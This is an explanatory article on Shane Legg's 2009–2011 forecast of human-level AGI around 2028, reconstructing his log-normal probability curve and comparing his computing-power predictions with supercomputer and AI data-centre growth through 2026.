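# Shane Legg's Forecast of Human-Level AI Around 2028

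## Who made the forecast and what it said

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in November 2010 and later became its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. In December 2009, Legg published a forecast on his personal blog. He wrote that AGI of roughly human level would most likely arrive in 2025, and that his average year, weighting each possible year by how probable he thought it, was 2028. He restated the forecast at the end of 2010 and again during 2011. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel read the old numbers back to him, and Legg replied that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

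### Legg in 2009

Legg wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting the next item in a sequence. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. No real computer can carry it out in full, so it is useful as a standard for how good prediction could get. He then worked as a software developer, for a time at Webmind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In the early 2000s he and Goertzel revived and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".

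Legg did his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of the best possible intelligent agent, and Legg (2008) explored that model in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. According to the abstract in USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the thesis defence, Hutter built AIXI by combining Solomonoff's predictor with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions. The predictor supplies the likely consequences of each course of action, and a search picks the one with the highest expected reward. The examiners, who included the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, accepted the thesis on 17 June 2008. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, gave Legg a $10,000 prize.

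None of this work required a date, or even a notion of "human level". Legg's thesis work included a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent on how well it does across a vast range of environments and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Humans have no special place on that scale. Legg later told Patel that he only gradually came to see human intelligence as the natural reference point, partly because people know what it is and how much it has changed the world.

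After a fellowship in finance, Legg took a research post at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a group at University College London that studies the brain with mathematical models. His supervisor was Peter Dayan, whose papers on dopamine and on learning from reward Legg recommended to his blog's readers. He met Demis Hassabis at the university in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

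Legg's talks around the time of the forecast reflect his move to neuroscience. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described one that Legg gave to about fifty people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. The last of its 43 slides presented "a vision of the early 2020's", a scenario that combined abundant computing power with brain-like learning. Legg had therefore settled on the general period two months before the blog post. Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, an events listing for a talk under his thesis title, outlines a talk that starts with the definition of intelligence, continues through Solomonoff and AIXI, and then considers whether the brain offers any useful lessons for building an AI. By March 2010 Legg had devoted a whole lecture to that question. In the abstract for Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach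 us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he argued that the fragments neuroscientists had pieced together already offered useful design insights for AGI.

Legg told a commenter on his blog that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers because they feared that colleagues would label them cranks. An academic who published a dated forecast in 2009 was therefore unusual even among people who took the idea seriously, and it would be a mistake to read Legg's numbers as the view of his field.

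### Terms

Legg's forecast is a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of his belief over the possible years. People who retell it usually quote one number from the curve, and they easily confuse the three candidates.

The mode, median and mean of the same forecast can be different years. Suppose a forecaster imagines ten equally likely futures, with AGI arriving in 2025 in four of them, in 2026 in two, in 2030 in two and in 2040 in two. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2025. The median is the middle year when the ten futures are put in order, here 2026, and AGI is as likely to arrive before it as after it. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the ten years. It is about 2029 because the two futures with a 2040 arrival pull it later.

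Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution peaks early and has a long tail of later years. He also gave a 90% credible region, a range of years that holds 90% of the probability, leaving 10% for all earlier and later years combined.

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer can do each second on numbers with a decimal point. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and one exaflop is 10^18. Legg gave the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers in FLOPS.

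### Where the year 2025 came from

The 2009 post was the first in which Legg gave a full set of figures for his forecast, but he wrote there that 2025 had been his prediction "for the last 10 years". In his year-end post of December 2010, he said the forecast dated from 1999 and had been consistent since.

His later account differs a little. When Patel asked how he had arrived at such an estimate so early, Legg said he first formed the beliefs behind it around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that this growth would raise the value of scalable algorithms, which keep improving as they get more computation and data. Researchers would therefore have a growing incentive to look for such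 algorithms and would probably find some. Each improvement would make data and hardware more valuable, which would draw in more investment. On the trends he saw, developers in the 2020s would be able to train models on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then that would eventually unlock AGI.

Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, so both dates could be true if Legg picked 2025 first and later found his reasons for it in the book. The discrepancy could also be a slip of memory. The 2009 and 2010 statements are much closer to the events, so 1999 is the better-supported date, though Legg is the only source for it.

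Legg's stated reasons have changed more than the date. His 2009 post did not use the growth of data, which is half of what he credited to Kurzweil in 2023. Neuroscience takes up much of the post but is absent from his 2023 explanation of how he chose the date. The post mentions Kurzweil only once, for his claim that computing power was growing double-exponentially, with the rate of growth itself rising exponentially. Legg wrote that he had "always been a bit sceptical of" this claim, and added that he now saw some evidence for it but doubted such growth would last much longer. What he told Patel may well be an accurate memory of how he thought around 2001, but the post is better evidence of what he argued in 2009.

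### The statements of 2009, 2010 and 2011

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), his annual review of predictions, Legg focused on AGI. He expected supercomputers to reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, so he thought computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle and the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He also thought the brain already offered a sensible-looking design to copy, based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have a working substitute for the cortex, the part he thought hardest to understand.

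Legg had named 2025 for a decade, but this time he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically. His most likely year was still about 2025, while his expected value was 2028. He said he had not grown more pessimistic during the year. The probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 raised the average, as the 2040 futures do in the example above. His 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had happened when it did. That is a convenient prediction for a forecaster, but it identifies a real difficulty, because his post gave no test that could settle the matter.

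Legg stated no conditions in 2009, but by giving 2028 as his expected value, he in effect assumed that nothing would permanently stop work on human-level AI. If there is even a small chance that an event never happens, the mean year of its arrival has no finite value.

In December 2010, a month after DeepMind's founding, Legg repeated the forecast in his next year-end post, with the same mean of 2028 and mode of 2025. He called the distribution log-normal and said it was the one he had given the year before, although he had not used that term in the 2009 post.

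Legg's next statement was a reply to a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and the risks of AI. The contributor was emailing researchers to find out how academics saw those risks, and published Legg's answers on 17 June 2011. He asked Legg for the years by which he would put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. A note defined this assumption as no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, without explaining the figures. Later in the interview, he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would no doubt be better than people at some things and worse at others.

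Finally, on 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he had decided "once again" to leave the prediction unchanged. He repeated the log-normal curve, the mean of 2028 and the mode of 2025, and for the first time in these year-end restatements he attached a condition of his own: that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". (He also added a shorter-range prediction, of an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years.)

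| Date | Numbers | Event forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009, blog | Mode about 2025; mean 2028; 90% region 2018 to 2036 | "Roughly human level AGI" | None stated |
| December 2010, blog | Log-normal; mode 2025; mean 2028 | "Roughly human level AGI" | None attached to the figures |
| June 2011, LessWrong interview | 10% by 2018; 50% by 2028; 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | No global catastrophe halts progress |
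| 31 December 2011, blog | Log-normal; mode 2025; mean 2028 | "Human level AGI" | Nothing like a nuclear war |

The conditions excuse a wrong forecast if a war or comparable disaster stops research. As worded in December 2011, they do not excuse one if the problem turns out to be harder than Legg thought or if investors lose interest. The June interviewer's note is looser, and a determined defender could use its phrase "favourable economic development" to excuse much more, but the phrase was the interviewer's and Legg never used it in his own posts.

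### The even chance by 2028

In a 2009 post, Legg gave 2028 as his mean estimate for the arrival of AGI. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 a year and a half later, in a June 2011 interview with LessWrong. Retellings usually misdate the 50% estimate to 2009.

Accounts of the forecast soon began to mix up its figures. In the same month as the original post, the blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put "2025!" in the headline and reported that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028", treating the mode and mean of one distribution as the ends of a range. He also wrote that Legg expected computers of 10^18 FLOPS to be commonplace by 2020, but Legg was writing about the fastest supercomputers. The figures were mixed up again in the interview with Patel, who read out the December 2011 wording, with its mean of 2028. Legg replied that his current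 view was a 50% chance by 2028. Press coverage then traced the 50% to the December 2011 blog post, which gives 2028 as a mean. Legg has since given the same odds and year for a more modest target. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now means an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

The error is small in practice. On a curve with a long right tail, the median falls before the mean, so the 2009 figures imply slightly better than even odds by 2028, and the retelling makes Legg sound slightly more cautious than he was. Quoting 2025 as "Legg's date" is more misleading. His 90% region covers nineteen calendar years, an average of just under 5% a year. He considered 2025 the most likely single year, with a probability somewhat above that average, but still thought human-level AI was unlikely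 to arrive in that particular year.

There is a larger discrepancy in Legg's own numbers for the late years. In 2009 he left at most 10% for all the years after 2036, but in June 2011 he left 10% for the years after 2050. The catastrophe condition cannot explain the change, because setting disasters aside should make the dates earlier. Six months later he described the forecast as unchanged. The mode and the mean had not changed, but the three years he gave LessWrong imply a wider spread than the range he published in 2009.

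## The probability distribution behind the dates

Legg never published an equation for his forecast, but it can be reconstructed from the mode of 2025 and mean of 2028 that he gave, because a log-normal curve has only two parameters. The curve can then be used to calculate the probability he implicitly gave to AGI by any date, and to check whether the other years he named are consistent with it.

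In January 2010, a few weeks after Legg's post, Wood (2010) wrote in *AI* that nobody could confidently date a breakthrough in general AI, and that the best anyone could offer was "a distribution of different dates with different probabilities". Two days later he added that without a roadmap of the steps to AGI, forecasters were only comparing intuitions. The same objection can be made to Legg's curve. The mathematics below can test whether his numbers are consistent with one another, but not whether they were right.

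### Why a waiting time suits this shape

AGI did not exist at the end of 2009, so a forecast made then should give no probability to earlier dates, but there is no matching limit on how late AGI might come. An ordinary bell curve extends equally far in both directions, so a wide one would put some probability in the past. The log-normal distribution avoids this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the wait for AGI. The wait is then always positive, even when its logarithm is negative.

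The log-normal also treats errors as ratios, so someone whose median guess is 16 years thinks a wait of under 8 years is as likely as one of over 32. The usual argument for this is that a project's length depends on several uncertain quantities multiplied together, such as the number of problems to solve and the time each one takes. Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent uncertain quantities tends towards a bell curve. Legg gave no reason for choosing the log-normal, and may simply have wanted a convenient curve with a long right tail.

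Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, drew a roughly bell-shaped probability curve for the arrival of machines vastly smarter than people in most domains, with a peak around 2025. A symmetrical bell curve could not represent Legg's beliefs, because its mode and mean are the same and his were three years apart.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear path to AGI. A Pareto curve is highest at its starting point and falls from there, with a much heavier tail than a log-normal. They meant it to describe a state of near-ignorance. A forecaster who uses a log-normal as narrow as Legg's must know more, enough to almost rule out the next few years and pick a later period as the most likely. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online discussion in which people posted their own curves, one contributor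 suggested a similar shape, with a later bump followed by a slow decline. The contributor thought another forecaster had put too much probability on the next few months and years, given the evidence against such early dates.

### Rebuilding the curve

The two adjustable numbers are μ (mu), the centre of the bell curve of logarithms, and σ (sigma), its spread. Writing exp(x) for the number e raised to the power x, which undoes a natural logarithm, the three averages are:

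- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The median wait is exp(μ) years, because half of the probability lies below μ on the logarithmic scale and converting back to years keeps the waits in the same order. The mean wait is longer because the conversion stretches long waits more than short ones. A wait one σ above the median on the logarithmic scale is further from it in years than a wait one σ below.

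The mode is earlier than the median for a less obvious reason. A step of fixed size on the logarithmic scale covers only a few years when the wait is short and many when it is long, so the same amount of probability has to stretch over more years at the late end. In the formula for the height of the curve at a wait of t years, this effect appears as the t in the denominator:

f(t) = exp(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²) / (t σ √(2π))

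The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at ln t = μ − σ². Greater uncertainty in the forecast means a larger σ, which moves the mode, median and mean further apart.

If time is measured from the start of 2010, and "2025" and "2028" mean the starts of those years, Legg's mode is 15 years and his mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode cancels μ and leaves exp(3σ²/2) = 18/15 = 1.2. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, so σ² is 0.122 and σ is about 0.35. Adding σ² to the natural logarithm of 15 gives a μ of 2.83. The median is exp(2.83), or 16.9 years after the start of 2010, which falls in December 2026.

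A σ of 0.35 means one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 1.4, so roughly two thirds of the probability covers waits of 12 to 24 years, from the end of 2021 to the start of 2034. The chance of AGI by various dates is as follows.

| Date | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|
| Start of 2018 | 1.6% |
| Start of 2020 | 6.5% |
| Start of 2025 | 36.4% |
| End of 2025 | 43.5% |
| End of 2026 | 50.4% |
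| Start of 2028 | 56.9% |
| End of 2028 | 62.9% |
| Start of 2030 | 68.3% |
| End of 2036 | 90.9% |
| Start of 2040 | 94.9% |
| Start of 2050 | 99.3% |

On this curve, the chance of human-level AI "by 2028" is about 57% if the phrase means before the year begins and about 63% if it includes the whole year. The curve also fits Legg's remark about the 2030s, since about 27% of the probability falls between 2030 and 2040 and only about 5% later.

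The decimals in the table are more precise than anyone's knowledge of Legg's beliefs can be. If he meant the middle of each year, the median moves to mid-2027 and the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 falls to about 60%. The starting date matters less. Setting it at the beginning of 2012, just after his last restatement, leaves the median at the end of 2026.

### The 90% region as a test

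The mode and mean alone are not enough to test whether Legg's beliefs followed a log-normal distribution, because some log-normal fits any pair of years in which the mean is later than the mode. His 90% region of 2018 to 2036 makes a test possible.

Many ranges hold 90% of the same distribution. One convention cuts 5% from each end, which on the rebuilt curve gives a range from mid-2019 to the beginning of 2040, a poor match for Legg's. Another convention takes the narrowest range that holds 90%. On a curve with a long right tail, this range starts and ends earlier than the first, because the late years add length but little probability. Here it runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, almost the range that Legg published. His range, from the start of 2018 to the end of 2036, holds 89% of the rebuilt distribution.

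Legg almost certainly meant the narrowest 90% range. A log-normal with 5% of its probability before 2018 and 5% after 2036 would peak in late 2022 and have its mean in late 2025, both about two years earlier than the dates he gave. A log-normal fitted to the narrowest range closely matches his dates, which suggests that he was already using one, or something very like it, in 2009, a year before he used the word.

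The rebuilt curve therefore puts unequal probability on either side of the region, with less than 2% on AGI before 2018 and about 9% on AGI after 2036. The forecast is still narrow, as Carl Shulman told Legg in the comments under the post.

### McFadzean's graph

The 2009 post linked to a graph David McFadzean had made of the prediction. The link later broke, and Tyler wrote in the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had uploaded a backup to his own page. The same chart seems to have resurfaced since. In *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, Mordi described a rising line for the cumulative probability, which passes 50% by the late 2020s, and a second line that peaks earlier and then drops. This description is compatible with a median at the end of 2026 but too loose to confirm it.

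About a year after the post, a participant in an online discussion of predictions for 2011 reported that Legg gave a 95% probability of human-level AI by 2045. Another participant was surprised but agreed after looking up the graph. The rebuilt curve reaches 95% about five years earlier, at about the start of 2040, and 98% by the start of 2045. Because it rises only three percentage points in those five years, someone reading a value off a chart could easily be a few years out. McFadzean may also have drawn a slightly wider curve than the log-normal that Legg later described.

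### The answers of June 2011

The LessWrong interview is much harder to reconcile with the rebuilt curve.

| Chance of human-level AI | Curve rebuilt from mode and mean | Legg's answer, June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | December 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | Mid-2036 | 2050 |

Legg's interview answers put more probability at both ends than the rebuilt curve does. He gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and left 10% for the years from 2050 onwards, while the curve gives roughly 2% and 0.7%.

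The three interview answers fit a log-normal of their own almost perfectly. Counted from the start of 2010, they are waits of 8, 18 and 40 years. Each is about 2.2 times the one before, and the 10%, 50% and 90% points of a log-normal are always separated by equal ratios. But this curve has a σ of about 0.63, nearly twice the earlier value, and it peaks in early 2022, with a mean in late 2031. No single log-normal can match both sets of numbers. One with a mean of 2028 that didn't reach 90% until 2050 would have to peak in early 2013 at the latest.

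Rounding in the 2009 figures does not explain this. Even if the mode and the mean were each off by half a year, in the directions that widen the curve most, the 90% date would still be in 2038. Rounding in the interview is more plausible, since people often say 2050 when they mean "around the middle of the century", but nearly fourteen years is a large gap to attribute to rounding. The other two interview answers, 2018 and 2028, both appear in the 2009 post, as the lower end of the 90% region and as the mean. Legg may have remembered these numbers and attached them to the wrong probabilities, though the only evidence for this is that the numbers match.

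Vague wording in the interview may also explain why Legg's early date moved earlier and his late date moved later. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, asked about "human-level machine intelligence" without defining it, and Legg called the term vague later in the interview. A forecaster who is unsure whether the target is lenient or strict has reason to spread his probability in both directions. This fits the change better than the possibility that Legg took the term to mean a harder target than the "roughly human level AGI" of his posts, which should have moved his late date later but not his early date earlier. Kruel put similar questions to 37 experts. According to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, his typical wording named a more definite target, an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

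The way a question is asked can also change the answers substantially. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave half of them fixed probabilities and asked for years, as Kruel did with Legg, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the even-odds date was 17 years away in the fixed-probability group and 34 years away in the other. Two forecasts can therefore differ by many years without any new evidence. This result does not explain Legg's answers, though, because in 2009 he had described a whole distribution, which neither group did, and in 2011 it was mainly the width of his forecast that changed.

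Kruel's format did tend to produce long tails. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* lists typical answers from several groups, and the gap between the 50% and 90% dates was 35 years in a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, 35 years in Kruel's interviews and 100 years in a poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011. The gap was 22 years in Legg's answers to Kruel, and it is under ten on the rebuilt curve.

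One reason for such tails is that human-level AI may never arrive. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran the Oxford poll, asked almost the same question that Kruel later put to Legg, but told participants they could answer "never". Of the 35 who responded, two implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three more put the probability that it would ever arrive between 50% and 90%.

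If Legg had kept his 2009 curve but assigned about 9% probability to human-level AI never arriving, the 50% date would have moved to September 2027 and the 90% date to 2050. Those are close to two of his three answers, but the 10% date would have been early 2021, which does not match the third. Legg did not mention assigning any probability to "never", and he went on quoting a mean date, which could not exist if he had literally done so.

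A real change of mind is the least likely explanation, because Legg would have had to widen his forecast by June, narrow it again by December and then describe it as unchanged. The available evidence is not enough to choose between the other explanations. The choice makes little difference to the chance of AGI by 2028, which is 50% in the interview and about 57% to 63% on the rebuilt curve, but it makes a large difference to the chance of a very long wait.

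### What would count against the forecast

A log-normal curve gives some probability to every future date, so the actual arrival date can't strictly contradict the forecast. It can only make the forecast look better or worse than competing forecasts.

Legg's 2011 forecast gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, so he thought it 90% likely that the year would pass without it. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry on a website that tracks AGI predictions, wrongly treats this outcome as a failed forecast. It records the forecast as closed, with a predicted arrival of 2018, and judges it incorrect because human-level AI had not arrived by then. The entry also attributes to Legg a sentence that does not appear in the interview it cites.

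On the rebuilt curve, human-level AI had only about a 7% chance of arriving in 2025 and a less than 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

The passing years do count for something. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a forum discussion, gives a formula for how much. Start with 90% confidence that AI will arrive somewhere on a given curve and 10% that it never will. Once a share p of the curve has passed without AI, the confidence should fall to (1 − p) / (1/0.9 − p). On Legg's rebuilt curve, an uneventful wait to the end of 2018 would leave the 90% almost untouched. It would fall to 84% by the end of 2025 if AGI had still not arrived, and to 45% by the end of 2036. An absence early in the range is weak evidence against the forecast, and the evidence becomes strong only when most of the curve has gone by. (Legg would also have to move his dates later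 as the years passed.)

If AGI arrives, the forecast can be scored with the logarithmic rule, a standard method that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. More probability on the right year means a higher score. The score is most informative when compared with another forecaster's. A forecaster in 2010 with no idea when AGI would come might have given 1% to each of the next hundred years. Legg's reconstructed curve outscores that forecast if AGI arrives between about mid-2017 and the start of 2040. If it arrives in 2025, Legg's curve will have given that year seven times as much probability. If it arrives in 2050, the uniform forecast will have given that year about eight times as much probability as Legg's curve, which will lose badly because its range is narrow. The wider forecast from the interview would lose by much less.

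Legg's most quoted number, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, is the hardest to evaluate. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance gets the same score whether or not it happens, so the outcome alone cannot show whether Legg's estimate was right. It can only show how he did compared with forecasters who were more confident in either direction. Someone who said 5% would score much worse than Legg if AGI arrived by then, and better if it did not.

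A reader would need many forecasts from Legg, rather than one forecast of a single event, to check his calibration, meaning whether the things he calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Surveys of AI researchers come closer to allowing this check because they cover dozens of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared one such set of predictions with what had happened since, but even there someone had to decide when each milestone had been reached. For example, the magazine dates an AI that sorts previously unknown objects into classes to 2021, while the researchers surveyed in 2022 put the even-odds date for it at 2025.

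## The argument from growth in computing power

Legg's curve peaks in the mid-2020s partly because he expected computers to be more than fast enough by then. His evidence in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* was a graph of the estimated speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous fifty years, which he had also shown in a talk at the Gatsby Unit. The speeds were scores on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations in high-precision arithmetic. The TOP500 project uses LINPACK to rank the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

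### The steps of the argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for fifty years.
2. This growth would roughly continue, to about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if it slowed a bit after 2020.
3. Computers of that speed are powerful enough for AGI.
4. Extra speed also helps researchers hunt for the right algorithms, and lets them get by with inefficient ones.
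5. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, and the main question is whether anyone can find the right algorithms.

Legg based the extrapolation on machines that engineers were already building or discussing. The next two points on his graph represented partly built supercomputers, and a more speculative point represented a first exaflop machine in 2019. IBM was discussing how to build that machine from the technology of a 20-petaflop computer due in a little over a year, and Legg had the impression from supercomputing websites that most specialists thought the target achievable. He added that people had told him in both 1990 and 2000 that the growth could not last another decade, and that they had been wrong both times.

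He never wrote down the third premise, and the post gives no figure for how much computing AGI needs. It compares 10^20 with the number of neurons in all human brains combined, but only to show how large 10^20 is. A crude count gives his assumption some support. A brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, each with several thousand connections. If every connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one operation, the total is somewhat under 10^17 operations a second. A machine of 10^18 FLOPS could then run a brain-sized system with less than a tenth of its capacity.

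Legg came closest to giving his own figure in the comments under *The Teenies*, a post of predictions for the 2010s, which he amended on 15 January 2010. He guessed that the hardware to simulate a system the size of the brain would exist in 15 to 25 years, between 2025 and 2035. Most of that range falls after the year he thought most likely for AGI. The two estimates are consistent if AGI needs less computing power than a brain simulation, and he probably thought it did, since he hoped to borrow the brain's design without copying its cells.

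Legg's case also drew on desktop computers. He had read that a PC with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10^13 FLOPS when multiplying matrices in single precision, a format with about half the digits of the one LINPACK uses. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training a neural network. He cited a paper in which less powerful versions of these cards trained large deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, around 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Researchers could therefore use a desktop to try out ideas that would recently have needed a supercomputer, which would help them find algorithms, as the fourth premise describes.

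### Objections from the comments

A commenter called Aron pointed out that the brain runs on 30 watts. He doubted that shrinking transistors would ever make computers that efficient, and thought something was "fundamentally amiss" with the direction of hardware. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. By that rule, a core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power, so a hundred such cores use as much power as the original and do ten times as much work, provided the task splits into many small parts. He thought this explained the brain's efficiency, since neurons fire hundreds of times a second and processors run at billions of cycles a second. He added that graphics chips were moving in the brain's direction but were still many orders of magnitude away.

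Aron was right about the gap, which hasn't closed. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is about as much power as 35 million brains use at 30 watts each, though one site runs many jobs at once, so this is not the power used by a single artificial mind. But the objection threatens the forecast only if nobody will pay for the electricity, and companies have been paying for it.

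Legg's post considered whether the brain is a quantum computer, in which case ordinary machines might need vastly more power to match it. He had asked a quantum physicist at University College London about recent papers claiming evidence that it is. The physicist had read them and said they relied on assumptions that essentially everybody in the field believed to be false.

Another commenter, samk, suggested that the brain might encode some of its problems in the shapes of proteins, which would find good solutions by settling into low-energy forms. Imitating that could take "a few more orders of magnitude" of computing power. Legg replied that quantum coherence could not survive in a warm, wet environment like the body. This does not answer samk, because proteins can settle into low-energy shapes without quantum coherence. A better reply would have been that nobody had evidence of the brain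 computing in this way. If three more orders of magnitude had been needed, sufficient hardware would have arrived more than a decade later, since a tenfold gain took four or five years on Legg's own trend.

### The exaflop, and how far off 10^20 is

In November 2009 the fastest computer on the TOP500 list was Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with a LINPACK score of just under 1.8 petaflops. To reach 10^18 FLOPS by the end of 2020, the record had to grow about 570-fold, but it grew only about 250-fold. According to TOP500 (2020), the leader in November 2020 was Japan's Fugaku at 442 petaflops, a little under half of what Legg predicted. If "by 2020" means before the year began, the record was the 149 petaflops of the American machine Summit, and his prediction was nearly seven times too high.

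On 30 May 2022, Frontier, another Oak Ridge machine, became the first computer in the TOP500 ranking to pass an exaflop. TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its score as 1.102 exaflops. That was 17 months after the end of 2020 and about three years after the grey point on Legg's graph. Frontier may not have been the first in the world, because China had stopped submitting its best computers to the ranking. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China was known to have several exascale-class machines. Legg had written that the pattern would "roughly hold" and lead to "about" 10^18, and a factor of two is a small error over a decade of exponential growth. The forecast still missed, and the miss was an early sign of a slowdown that became much worse.

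The slowdown had begun before Legg wrote. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown in TOP500 performance growth to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without getting hotter. Once that stopped, faster supercomputers mostly needed more processors and more electricity. A change one year old would barely have shown on a fifty-year logarithmic graph, and Legg instead saw some evidence in his data that growth had been speeding up.

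The latest TOP500 list came out on 16 November 2026. LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads it at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The ten fastest machines had not changed since June, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in the whole list, the fewest ever.

| Machine | List | LINPACK, exaflops | Mixed precision, exaflops |
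|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | November 2020 | 0.442 | 2.0 |
| Frontier, United States | May 2022 | 1.102 | 6.86 |
| El Capitan, United States | June 2026 | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| LineShine, China | June 2026 | 2.198 | 7.92 |

Measured by LINPACK, the fastest machine on the list would still have to be 45 times faster to reach 10^20 FLOPS. For a machine to reach that speed by the last list before 2030, the record would have to grow about 3.6-fold every year. It grew about 1.3-fold a year from November 2020 to November 2026, and at that rate it would reach 10^20 around 2041. Legg allowed for growth to slow "a bit" after 2020, but his two figures still imply a hundredfold gain over the 2020s, compared with a fivefold gain so far, more than halfway through the decade.

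Physics does not rule out a machine that runs at 10^20 FLOPS. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's efficiency as 52 billion operations a second per watt. At that rate, the machine would need 1.9 gigawatts, nearly twice the power of the largest AI data centre. Companies now build data centres on that scale, though for a different kind of arithmetic.

### Why precision changes the verdict

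LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen significant digits. Engineers simulating an aircraft wing may need that accuracy, because small errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks usually need less accuracy. Each artificial neuron adds up many products, so the rounding errors largely cancel, and training can correct for much of what remains. Developers therefore use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers for most of the computation. Circuits that multiply these shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy, so designers can fit many more on a chip.

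The right-hand column of the table shows the effect on a single machine. The mixed-precision test also solves a system of linear equations, but it allows low-precision arithmetic in intermediate steps. El Capitan runs it nine times faster than the standard test. LineShine runs it only 3.6 times faster, because it has no dedicated low-precision hardware. Fugaku scored 1.4 exaflops on this test in June 2020, which TOP500 described as the first benchmark result above one exaflop at any precision. Legg's 2020 figure was therefore correct if low-precision arithmetic counts.

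The difference is far larger for data centres built for AI. Epoch AI estimates their capacity by adding up the peak 8-bit speed of all their chips. Its unit is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 50,500 H100s make 10^20. Epoch's list of record holders starts in August 2024 with a Google site equivalent to 80,000 H100s, so a single facility had passed Legg's figure at 8 bits by then at the latest. The next record holder, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 100,000 in early September 2024, enough for about 10^20 at 16 bits, where an H100 runs half as fast. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its 1.5 million H100 equivalents can perform about 3 × 10^21 operations a second, thirty times what Legg expected before 2030.

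These totals overstate the data centres' advantage over LineShine. A LINPACK score measures one machine's performance on one problem, and even LineShine, which does well, reaches only 80% of its theoretical peak. Epoch's figures are theoretical peaks for whole sites, which their owners may split among many users. Even after a substantial reduction, however, 3 × 10^21 would still be far above LineShine's 2 × 10^18.

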